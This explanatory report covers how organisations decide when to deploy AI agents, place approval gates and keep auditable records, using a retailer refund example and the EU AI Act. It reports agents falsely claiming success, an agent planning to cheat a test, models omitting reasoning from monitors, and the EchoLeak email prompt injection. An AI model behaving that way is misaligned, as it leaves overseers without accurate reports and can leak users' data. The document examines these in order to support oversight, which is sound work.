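# Criteria for deploying AI agents: tracing failures and placing human approval gates

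## What it means to trace an agent's failure and to place an approval gate

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools that act on other systems. A chatbot returns text for its user to act on, while an agent can itself change a file, cancel an order or pay out money. Software developers use agents to write and test code, and businesses use them for customer service, research and office work.

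Before an organisation lets an agent act on its behalf, it has to settle how auditable the agent will be and where to place approval gates. Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the agent can establish from records what happened, where it went wrong and who authorised it. An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person approves or rejects it.

### How a run unfolds

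An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot reach a mailbox or a payment system on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, provides access. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, passes the model's requests to those tools, stores the state of the work, and can pause and resume a run. Each request to use a tool, for example to read a file or send an email, is called a tool call.

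*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research up to August 2026, represents the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates its authority. The review attributes any test result to the full configuration, not to the model alone. Its evidence includes SWE-agent, a programming agent whose developers showed that the design of the commands and feedback given to a model can alter its performance while the model stays the same. A failure can therefore start in the harness as well as in the model.

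Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle customer emails, with five tools for reading emails, looking up orders, cancelling orders, issuing refunds and writing replies. Here M is a model that the retailer rents from an AI company, H is the software that the retailer's developers built around the model, E is the mailbox, the order database and the payment system, and U is the retailer. Zhu and Cai keep affected people, here the customers, separate from these four because they bear the consequences without having delegated anything, and so need their own way to complain and obtain redress.

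Suppose that the retailer holds every refund above €100 for an employee's approval. A customer writes that the kettle from her last order arrived cracked, and asks for her money back. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the email.
2. It looks up the customer's orders. The database returns two: a coffee machine for €240, ordered on 9 June, and a kettle for €40, ordered on 2 June.
3. It requests a refund of €240 on the more recent order, the coffee machine. An employee approves, and the payment system pays.
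4. It writes to the customer that the money for her kettle is on its way.

Each of these is a step, which is one turn of the run and can be a message, a decision or a tool call. After every tool call, the harness feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step from everything that has accumulated so far. The trace is the ordered record of all this, including the inputs, messages, tool calls and results. An effect is the change that an action makes in the outside system, as shown in that system's own records. In this case, the effect is that €240 left the retailer's account.

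### Three questions inside "auditable"

People who call a system auditable may mean that they can find out what happened, which step caused it, or who authorised it. The retailer might well be able to answer one of these questions but not the others, because the answers are in different records.

To establish what happened, an investigator has to check the effects of the agent's actions. The payment system's records show a refund of €240 for a coffee machine, while the agent's reply mentions a kettle. An investigator who read only the agent's messages would think the agent had succeeded. Zhu and Cai accordingly call an outcome "verifiable" only if someone can check it against evidence outside the model's own narrative.

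Investigators use the trace to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, which researchers call failure attribution. They look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This error may occur several steps before the damage shows. The refund request at step 3 seems to be the error, since the database listed a kettle. But if the lookup had returned only order numbers, dates and prices, the model could not have seen which order contained the kettle. The repair would then belong in the lookup tool, or in an instruction to ask the customer when an order is unclear.

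Authorisation is a separate matter. The employee authorised this €240 refund. No employee would have reviewed a €60 refund, and the authority would have come from whoever set the €100 limit and connected the agent to the payment system. A trace that records only the model's steps omits both of these people. Zhu and Cai observe that an agent can match the reference tool call in a test without any proof that the action was authorised or produced the desired final state. An authorised action can also be wrong, as the €240 refund was.

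### Approval, monitoring and review

A checkpoint is a planned point at which a person reviews the agent's work, before or after it takes effect. An approval gate is a stricter checkpoint, where the harness holds the action until the person decides. Organisations also monitor runs, which means a person or program watches the work in progress and can halt it or take over.

A gate can stop the €240 before it leaves the account, but the customer has to wait until an employee is free. Monitoring doesn't slow the agent, but it helps only if the person watching notices the mistake in time, and a refund goes through in seconds. Zhu and Cai warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Review afterwards is the cheapest option, since the retailer can check a sample of finished runs, and it can reveal patterns that no single case would show. It cannot prevent mistakes,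 so it protects the retailer only where actions are reversible, meaning that somebody can undo the effect at acceptable cost within the time it takes to notice the mistake. Staff can reinstate a cancelled order while the goods are still on the shelf, but money is harder to get back from a customer, and nobody can unsend an email.

A retailer that writes rules in advance may still need a person to decide some cases. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot specify every permission beforehand, because new sub-goals come up during a run and many decisions depend on meaning. Software can instantly check a €300 cap on refunds, but checking whether a refund matches the item that broke requires reading the email. In practice, developers combine rules with human approval. Of the 21 production agent systems that Wang and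 colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval during the run, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write policies for it. The systems the paper names are mostly programming tools, so the counts are a better guide to software development than to retail.

### Why gates and records depend on each other

An approval gate can be no more reliable than the information it gives the reviewer. The employee who approved the €240 refund may not have been careless. Suppose the approval screen showed an order number, the words "damaged item" and an amount within the retailer's normal range. Nothing looked unusual. Only the customer's email, which was about a kettle, would have exposed the mistake, and the screen did not show it.

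The source of that record also matters. If the harness shows the employee only the agent's own summary, a misreading at step 3 will probably appear there too, and the employee will have nothing independent to check it against. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that verification in general should compare the observed state of the outside system with the objective, instead of relying on the model's own report of success. For the retailer, this means showing the customer's own words next to the order as it appears in the database.

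Tracing a failure also depends on what the approval gate records. Suppose that a month later, an investigator finds only a log entry showing that an employee approved the refund at 14:02. If the screen showed the email and the employee missed the mismatch, the problem is attention or workload. If the screen left the email out, the problem is the design, and retraining the employee would not fix it. The investigator can tell these cases apart only with a record of what the reviewer saw and decided. Without one, the investigation stops at the gate, where responsibility passed from the software to a person.

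### Why approving every step has become impractical

The most cautious option is to require human approval for every step. This is tedious but possible on a short run, and practitioners have reported in interviews and surveys that most of their deployed agents run only a few steps before a person intervenes. But models can now handle much longer work.

The usual measure is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent should complete at a given success rate. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's evaluations of public models. Recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish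 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report that takes the figure from the technology site The Information. The length of such tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Wang and colleagues describe how reorganising a program's login code, a job much smaller than a week's work, can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file written, command run or outside service called. They offer this as a typical case and did not measure it, but a week-long job would clearly set off many more. A person who approved every step would give up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and would be judging steps whose purpose is hard to see one at a time.

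The retailer's runs are short, but their number is a problem. If the agent handles 400 emails a day, with four steps per email and half a minute per approval, approving every step would take staff more than 13 hours a day. If one email in five leads to a refund and the retailer requires approval only for refunds, that would fall to 40 minutes.

None of this makes it safe to let an agent run alone for days. Researchers commonly quote METR's horizons at a 50% success rate, far below what most businesses would accept, and Zhu and Cai point out that human completion time is a proxy for task complexity, not a measure of how long an agent can safely go unattended. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks.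 Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Performance on everyday work may lag further behind. Faisal notes that the human times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates. He also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about their internal use to calculate the horizon on real tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam's figures were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. This is one person's second-hand estimate and deserves little weight on its own, but it suggests that a benchmark figure can be far from the reliability a deployment needs. The organisation therefore has to choose which actions to hold for a person's approval, and it depends on the trace for everything else.

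### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act covers both tracing and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and must support monitoring once it is in use. Article 14 requires that the systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

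Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For these systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. In this one case the law also links the gate to the record, because Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who did the checking.

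These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

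Annex III does not cover an agent that answers emails and refunds kettles, so the retailer would have no duty under either article. That could change if the retailer also used the agent to assess customers' creditworthiness for paying in instalments.

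## Judging whether a task is fit for an agent

Before the retailer designs a gate or a log, it has to decide whether an agent should handle refunds at all. Ordinary software can apply fixed rules, and a single call to a language model can sort an email into a category. Developers can also chain several calls in a fixed order, which makes a workflow. In an agent, the model chooses the next step. A company can also drop the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, suggests that organisations consider eliminating low-value processes before automating them.

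Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, treat the choice of whether to use an agent as a problem of requirements engineering, the part of software development that settles what a system must do. Their "delegated-autonomy boundary" is the set of decisions about what a system may do, with what authority and oversight, and when control returns to a person. They argue that developers bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings. To fix this, they propose an Agency Justification Record, a short document that a team completes before deciding to use an agent.

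### The justification record

The record covers six criteria:

1. **Open-ended structure.** Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps in advance.
2. **Unstructured context.** The work depends on interpreting free text or ambiguous observations, where fixed rules tend to break.
3. **Actions across systems.** The task involves inspecting or changing outside systems, not only producing text.
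4. **Evaluable progress.** Success criteria or intermediate checks expose a bad run before it does harm.
5. **Bounded risk.** The team can specify before deployment how it will contain harm, through sandboxes (isolated environments), reversible actions, rate limits, approval gates or human takeover.
6. **Advantage over the baseline.** The team names in advance a measurable gain that would justify the added complexity.

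A strong candidate meets most of these criteria. However many it meets, a task is unfit for an agent if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team proposes several agents because the design looks neat rather than because it has shown gains.

In Arora and colleagues' first example, a system that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital meets all six criteria, and its team commits to cutting delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Without a threshold set beforehand, the team could always find a reason to call the agent a success. In the second example, an agent that comments on programmers' code changes fails because the steps are largely predictable, the material is structured, the agent only reads, and the expected gain is slight, although its progress is easy to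 check and its risk is small. A prompted model would be enough, and the record of the rejected proposal preserves the reasons for choosing the simpler design.

The code reviewer would have been safe but unnecessary. It is harder to decide when an agent would be useful but risky, because the features that make it useful also make it harder to trust. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists task complexity and the agent's freedom to choose its steps among the factors that make errors more likely. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, accordingly gives agents the most autonomy on well-structured tasks, the kind that Arora and colleagues would often leave to a workflow.

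### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Arora and colleagues cite both companies for the advice to start with the simplest solution and use agents only for open-ended tasks. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends almost exactly this. It states that a single model call with relevant documents and examples is usually enough. It reserves agents for problems whose steps developers cannot predict, because agents cost more, take longer and can compound their own errors.

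OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends considering agents for work that has resisted automation because it needs nuanced judgement, has accumulated unmanageable rules or relies heavily on free text. For a task that clearly shows none of these signs, "a deterministic solution may suffice". All three signs concern whether a task needs an agent. The guide covers harm later, as a matter of safeguards for an agent the reader has already decided to build. A retailer that used only these signs could approve a task whose mistakes it had no way to detect.

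The advice on using several agents is consistent with the record. OpenAI recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent first, and Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* recommends adding loops of evaluation and revision only where developers can measure the improvement. Both companies sell model use, which makes their advice to use less of it somewhat more credible.

### Three tasks at the retailer

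Suppose the retailer considers an agent for answering order-status questions, issuing refunds and changing prices across its catalogue of 8,000 products.

| Criterion | Order status | Refunds | Catalogue prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended structure | No: look up, then reply | Partly: some cases need questions or a photo | Yes, if the agent studies competitors |
| Unstructured context | Only the customer's email | Yes | Yes |
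| Actions across systems | Reads orders, sends a reply | Pays out money | Changes live prices |
| Evaluable progress | Yes, against the order database | Partly: the database cannot show whether an item broke | No: sales figures come too late |
| Bounded risk | Yes | With limits, tool checks and a gate | Only if a person publishes the prices |
| Advantage over the baseline | Unlikely | To be measured | To be measured |
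| Result | Workflow | Agent within limits | Agent drafts, person decides |

Answering **order status** emails does not suit an agent because the task is not open-ended. A model extracts the order number from the email, ordinary code looks up the delivery status, and a template puts it in a reply. If the email also contains a complaint, the workflow can pass it to an employee. An agent might handle the same emails correctly, but it would add cost and new ways to fail.

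**Refunds** suit an agent only if the risk is limited. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits an agent, and Anthropic calls customer support, including refunds, a natural fit. Anthropic also uses refund requests as an example for a workflow that only sorts messages. The retailer can combine the two by having a workflow recognise refund requests and an agent handle them.

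An agent's tools can provide much of the protection against gaps in its written policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the policies of two simulated customer services, one for a shop and one for an airline, and found gaps in both. The shop's tools ran 32 checks and moved each order into a status that blocked further changes, which kept the three models tested from acting on the gaps. The airline's policy stated that the booking software did not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. Gaps affected seven of the airline's 50 tasks, and the models succeeded on 37% of attempts at those tasks, compared with 51% at the others. The airline's rules were also more complicated, and Cao cautions that two services are too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of the tools.

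The retailer's payment tool could block a second refund on the same order, or any refund above the price paid. Neither check would have stopped the €240 refund for the cracked kettle, because the coffee machine did cost €240. A confirmation step might have stopped it. In *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated industries, the agent prepares a draft and the software submits it only after the customer has confirmed the required fields. A customer who had to confirm "coffee machine, €240" would probably have noticed the mistake, though a dishonest one might not have reported it.

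A cap on what an agent can pay does not stop it from promising more. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a case in which a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. The agent would be wrong to promise the money or to claim that it has passed the request to the finance department. In another case, the customer has written in the support ticket that an employee already agreed to a full refund. The retailer's plan for limiting harm therefore has to cover what the agent writes as well as what it pays.

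The task also needs a definition of success that covers how the agent did the work, as well as whether the right customer got the right amount. Seven models produced 840 runs on *CXBench*. Of these, 69.29% reached the correct outcome, but only 13.81% also followed the required process, such as explaining the customer's rights or obtaining authorisation. About four in five of the runs with the correct outcome therefore broke a process rule. The benchmark covers banking, insurance and similar fields, so a shop with fewer duties would probably see a smaller gap between the two rates.

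**Setting catalogue prices** fails the criterion of evaluable progress. If the retailer only wants to raise every price by 3%, a short script will do it. An agent becomes attractive when the task is to read competitors' websites and work out a new price for each product. The harness can reject absurd results, such as any change above 10%, but no rule can establish that €229 is a better price than €240 for the coffee machine. Sales figures might settle it weeks later, but they would also reflect the season and what competitors did in the meantime.

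A wrong price can also be hard to undo, even though staff can reset it in seconds. IMDA notes that changes are hard to reverse once they trigger obligations such as a contract or a sale. If the coffee machine sells for €24 overnight, staff can correct the price in the morning, but they still have to honour or cancel the night's orders. So the agent is permitted to research and draft a price list, but not to publish it.

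### Should irreversibility disqualify an agent?

Read strictly, Arora and colleagues' disqualifying condition, "irreversible *or* high-stakes", would rule out the refund agent too, since money is hard to recover. It would also rule out their own hospital system, which has direct consequences for patient safety. That system passes because the team has forbidden it the gravest actions: it may draft discharge instructions, but it may not sign the discharge order or send the instructions to the patient. Their list of forbidden actions also uses a narrower wording than the condition, "irreversible high-stakes modifications".

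The first reason to keep some tasks from agents altogether is that approval gates can fail. An employee approved the mistaken €240 refund, and other reviewers will miss other mistakes. A retailer can absorb an occasional wrong refund, but not the deletion of its only copy of the customer records. Careful review is also expensive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, points out that for high-consequence tasks the cost of monitoring may make a human worker the cheaper choice. The strictest advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

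However, a ban on irreversible actions would also rule out much harmless work. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible, so under a strict ban no agent could email a customer. They propose tighter limits on the agent's authority instead. OpenAI recommends that people oversee order cancellations, large refunds and payments until confidence in the agent has grown, which assumes that agents will perform these actions. Even the five countries' guidance includes human approval before high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks.

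Companies can judge each type of action separately rather than accept or reject an agent outright. Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, although Dayos intends to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve.

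The most important criterion is whether a person can realistically review the action. An approval gate is enough if a reviewer can check the action before it takes effect and the organisation could bear the loss if the reviewer missed something. Refunds meet both conditions. If either condition fails, the agent should not be able to take the action at all. *HAIF* similarly restricts AI on high-consequence tasks that are poorly structured or hard to verify, but allows limited autonomy on high-consequence tasks that people can check and the system has already handled well.

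### The evidence behind the lists

These lists rest on expert judgement. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners, one from enterprise software and one from healthcare, and describe validation on real systems as the next step. Anthropic draws on work with "dozens of teams" and OpenAI on its customers' deployments, but neither guide includes data on how many projects followed the advice or how they fared. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for the requests its agent resolves.

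*STRIDE* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring method, built at IBM, that recommends a model call, an assistant or an agent based on factors such as depth of reasoning, number of tools and need for memory. Three specialists in incident response and two in legal compliance helped validate and adjust it. On 30 tasks, the method chose correctly 92% of the time, against 68% for a simple rule based on reasoning and tools. This result shows that a formula can reproduce experts' choices, but not that the chosen systems worked better in use.

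None of these groups tested the lists directly by scoring many tasks, deploying agents on all of them and checking whether agents failed more often on the low-scoring tasks. Until somebody does, the lists are most useful for finding questions a team cannot answer, such as how it would notice a bad run.

### Why a more capable model is not enough

A better model may misread fewer emails, but it cannot make a payment reversible or tell from the database whether a kettle was cracked, because those limits come from the task and the tools. A better model also improves simpler alternatives such as workflows, so the agent's advantage over them may shrink.

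Capability also doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Each task was run five times and scored for consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task the agent always or never completes scores 1, while one it completes four times out of five scores 0.36. Accuracy improved substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

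The newest models tested broke far fewer rules in customer service, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain. Models released since the test may do better.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. At the retailer's 80 refunds a day, it would fail eight times a day. *HAIF* classes any system as "Unproven" on a type of task it has never performed, whatever its general capabilities. If the retailer switches to a stronger model, it still has to show that the new agent can handle refunds.

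## Keeping a record from which a failure can be traced

Even a well-chosen refund agent will sometimes pay the wrong amount, and the retailer can find out why only from what its systems stored at the time. Unlike an employee, the model keeps no memory of a run beyond what the harness saves. If someone asked it about last week's refund, it would produce a plausible explanation from whatever text came with the question.

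*Visibility into AI Agents*, an early proposal, recommended activity logs so that investigators could trace harm to its source. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) worked out what investigators would need. They borrowed from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and divided the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available during the run. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking or misreading an input.

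To tell these causes apart, they ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. If a filter in the harness cut off the second half of a customer's email, the model's log would show only a short email, and the filter's log would show what was removed. System documentation gives the exact version of the model, the changes to the software around it, and settings such as the degree of randomness. After a serious incident, investigators may also need access to the system to rerun what happened. Tool information covers what each tool can do, any errors it returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

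EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates how hard it is to explain a failure without such records. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had confused the hidden instructions with the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To tell, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences. However, they did not test whether investigators with all these records find the cause more often.

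### One wrong refund, field by field

Ezell and colleagues concentrate on the agent and its tools, but where people approve actions, the record must also cover their part. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend linking each action to the original request, the permission and policy behind it, and any checks. The retailer should add the approval request exactly as the employee saw it.

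A short record of the €240 refund for the cracked kettle might look like this. For each field, the last column gives the question that nobody could answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 5127, 12 June, 14:01 to 14:03 | Which entries in the different systems belong together? |
| Versions | Model of 20 May, instructions version 14, harness version 3.2 | Did a recent change cause the error, and which other runs might share it? |
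| Customer's request | Full email: the kettle from her last order arrived cracked | What should the agent have done? |
| Tool calls and results | Lookup returned order 1182 (coffee machine, €240) and order 1169 (kettle, €40). Agent requested €240 on order 1182 | Did the agent have the information it needed, and where did it go wrong? |
| Permissions in force | Refunds above €100 need an employee's approval. Limit set by the head of customer service on 3 March | Was the agent acting within its authority, and who granted it? |
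| Approval request as shown | Order 1182, "damaged item", €240 | Could the employee have noticed the mistake? |
| Decision | Approved at 14:02 by employee 31, six seconds after opening | Who authorised this payment? |
| Effect | Payment system: order 1182 had no earlier refund; €240 paid once, at 14:02 | Did the money leave the account, and how often? |
| Reply to customer | The money for the kettle is on its way | What does the customer believe has happened? |

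Some missing fields can lead an investigator to a wrong answer instead of leaving an obvious gap. Without a record of the agent's permissions from that day, the investigator would probably look up the current refund limit. If the retailer has since lowered it from €100 to €50, an old €80 refund that nobody reviewed would look like a breach, although the agent had acted within its authority. Without the tool results, a faulty lookup would look like a misreading by the model.

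The versions matter for reruns too. An investigator who repeats the case with newer instructions may see a correct refund and wrongly conclude that the original input caused the failure. Even with identical versions, one good rerun proves little, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. The retailer would have to repeat the case several times, and if it rents the model, it can do that only while the AI company still offers that version.

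### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent's reply belongs in the record because the customer relied on it, but it is poor evidence of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. In each run, software compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Agents failed 895 of the 4,029 retail runs, and in 47% of these failures, or about one retail run in ten, the closing message claimed success. For example, an agent might report that it had submitted a return when the database contained none.

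Advani identified these claims by searching for set phrases, and a manual check of 200 failures agreed with the search in 91.5% of cases. False claims made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so the retailer cannot assume that the overall figure applies to its own agent.

Programming agents make similar claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its code to a different branch from the one its colleagues were reviewing. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study. When several agents work together, the final report may also be second-hand. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without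 verifying them.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, found 679 reports (10.3%) of agents misstating their own actions. The percentage doesn't measure how often agents do this, because people rarely write about runs that went well and can't report false claims they never discovered.

A second model that reads the transcript may be misled by the same confident language. Advani asked five models to judge whether runs had succeeded, and scored them on how reliably they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, but no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple text classifier trained on labelled runs did better. When it flagged one run in ten for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's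 flags were false alarms. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the outside system directly.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an investigator. Ezell and colleagues consider this text relevant to all three groups of causes, and cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat in a test by skipping part of it. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In Advani's failed runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

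Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete guide to how a model reached a result. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes tests of new models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing down any steps, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a test instructs them to. AISI gave no figures for such omissions in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve, although it calls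 its own measures imperfect.

The refund agent's written reasoning may leave out the decisive step, which is a more likely problem for the retailer than an agent that is hiding something. If the reasoning mentions that the coffee machine is the most recent order, the investigator has a lead to check against the lookup result. But the agent may have chosen the order for that reason even if the text doesn't mention it.

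### Who should write the record

The systems around the agent should therefore write the record, and the agent should be unable to change it. The harness can log each tool call as it passes through, while the order database and payment system log what they receive and do. The harness then sends its entries to a separate store that accepts additions but no edits, and the agent has no password for that store. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have already had to deal with altered transcripts.

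Shi and DiFranzo recommend making records tamper-evident, so that any later change can be detected. One common method is to give each entry a code calculated from its own contents and the code of the entry before it. If somebody changes a recorded €240 to €40, the codes no longer match.

A protected record can still be wrong about what happened, so the retailer has to check it against the refunds actually paid. Every night, a script could compare the refunds in the payment system with the agent's requests and the employees' decisions. It would list any refund without a request, any large refund without an approval, any approval without a refund, and any duplicates. Testers can make the same comparison before release.

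The nightly check would miss the kettle refund because the request, the approval and the payment all match. So employees would also need to read a sample of complete records.

### When the harness restarts

Developers often run an agent in a container, a package that holds a program and the other software it needs. The platform that runs the container can stop and replace it at any time, for example to install an update, which erases anything stored only inside the container. But an agent may need to wait hours or days for a person's approval.

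*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined this conflict in 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents. Of these, 265 needed to keep information, such as conversations or paused runs, between requests. In 37.4% of the 265, that information would be lost when the program restarted, and in 41.5% when the platform replaced the container. Of the 56 systems that pause for a person and could be assessed, 23 would lose the paused run on a restart.

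At the retailer, a refund might be waiting for approval when the employees go home. If an update replaces the container overnight, the request may be lost, and the customer will be waiting for a refund that no employee knows to review.

A restart can also cause an action to happen twice. When LangGraph resumes an interrupted run, it repeats the step that was in progress. If the harness stopped after the refund went through but before saving the result, the agent could refund the customer again. Mastouri and colleagues stopped one system just after an external action and sent the request again, and the system repeated the action. Developers can prevent duplicates by giving each action a unique key, so that the payment system rejects a second refund with the same key.

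Orderly shutdowns can also fail. LangGraph's production server allows 180 seconds for running work to finish, but Docker, a common container platform, forces a program to stop after 10 seconds by default. The researchers could check this setting in eight deployments, and all eight had kept the default. A forced stop could lose the run and any log entries that the harness had not yet saved.

The researchers then ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, crashes and replacements. Fourteen of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code occurred. The two exceptions were in the same system, which had safeguards that its public files did not show. The percentages describe public projects on GitHub, and commercial systems may differ.

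The study measured the working state an agent needs to continue, not a log kept for investigators. If a team uses that saved state as its trace, losing the run means losing the trace too, though a log sent to a separate store may survive. The retailer can check its own setup by restarting the harness while a test refund awaits approval, then confirming that the request and its record are still there and that the refund goes through only once.

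### Storage, privacy and staff

Storage should be cheap for a retailer with 400 short emails a day. It costs more for agents that work in a browser, because their logs may include images of every page. Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which at the time stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions and online purchases. Thirty days would be too short for refunds if customers or accountants discover mistakes months later. AI companies also offer some customers agreements to store nothing. If the retailer has one, its own copy may be the only one.

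Storing records for longer increases the risk to privacy, because customers' emails contain names and addresses, and sometimes details about their health or family. Shi and DiFranzo propose collecting only what a defined purpose requires, restricting access by role and preserving more when a dispute begins. The retailer could keep amounts, times, versions and decisions for several years, but delete the text of emails after a few months unless somebody has questioned the refund. Investigators would then be unable to fully reconstruct an undisputed refund, so the retailer would have to accept that some problems discovered after the deletion will remain unexplained.

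The record also shows what employees do. An entry showing that employee 31 approved a refund in six seconds may help explain a mistake, but a manager could also use it to rank staff by speed. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping (*Accountability Capture*, 2025). One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The retailer therefore has to prevent both its staff and the agent from tampering with the record.

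In the same survey, however, 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some said employees had become more careful. These figures may not apply to people who approve an agent's actions, because the sample came from an online recruitment platform, most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and the questions covered algorithmic systems in general.

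Respondents suggested explaining to staff why the organisation needs the data. The retailer could also promise not to use approval times to assess individuals. Otherwise, an employee who knows about the timer can leave the screen open for a minute before clicking "approve", and the entry will no longer be evidence of how carefully they read the request.

### Who can use the record

A complete log may still be useful only to the developers who built the agent. Shi and DiFranzo argue that accountability requires somebody who can question an action, judge it and demand a correction. A log can provide evidence for that process but cannot replace it. Ezell and colleagues argue that when a company keeps incident data to itself, outsiders cannot check the analysis and the company has little incentive to publish findings that make it look bad.

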